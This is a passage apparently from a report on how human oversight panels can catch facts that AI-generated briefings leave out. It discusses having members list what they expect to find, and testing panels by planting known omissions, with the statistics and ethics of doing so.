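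The closest evidence is encouraging. The Habermas Machine gave more weight to minority views after participants had criticised its first statement. The AI judges that Fox and colleagues tested found omissions more easily when they listed the facts in the consultation before looking at the note. Panel members may likewise benefit from listing what they expect to find in a briefing before they open it. For example, a member who has listed incident reports from the wards is more likely to notice if the briefing contains none.

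Asking the question takes only a few minutes, but it can produce a long list of trivial gaps, and someone has to follow up the serious ones. It can also falsely reassure the panel. If no member has opened the audit annex, none will notice that the briefing leaves it out, and five blank answers will look like confirmation that the briefing is complete. The list of unquoted documents suggested earlier would give members a place to start checking.

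### Planting omissions to test the panel

Airports use Threat Image Projection to test whether security screeners notice weapons. The software inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately shows the screener whether they caught them. The EDPS recommends the method to keep overseers alert when real failures are rare, but gives no figures for how much it improves detection.

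A panel could have someone remove a known, important fact from a briefing and record whether any member asks about it. This would measure how likely members are to fill in what a briefing omits, which studies of AI summaries leave unknown. It would also give the panel feedback that its real decisions can't, because whoever removed the fact knows the right answer.

Measuring a panel's detection rate precisely would take many cases. If a panel catches 10 of 20 planted omissions, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate is about 27% to 73%. A busy tribunal could collect 20 tests in weeks, while a board that decides on four releases a year would need five years. The choice of omissions also matters, because a test that removes only obvious facts would overstate how well the panel detects omissions.

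Removing a fact from someone's benefit claim is ethically different from adding a fictional gun to an X-ray image, because the missing fact could affect the decision on the claim. The organiser must restore it before the panel decides, and someone outside the panel must be responsible for checking that this happens. Members may also resent the test or begin to suspect every gap, though a little suspicion is good for an oversight panel. Using closed cases avoids most of these problems. For example, a hospital committee could review last year's file on another AI tool with one incident report removed, and nobody's treatment would depend on whether it noticed.
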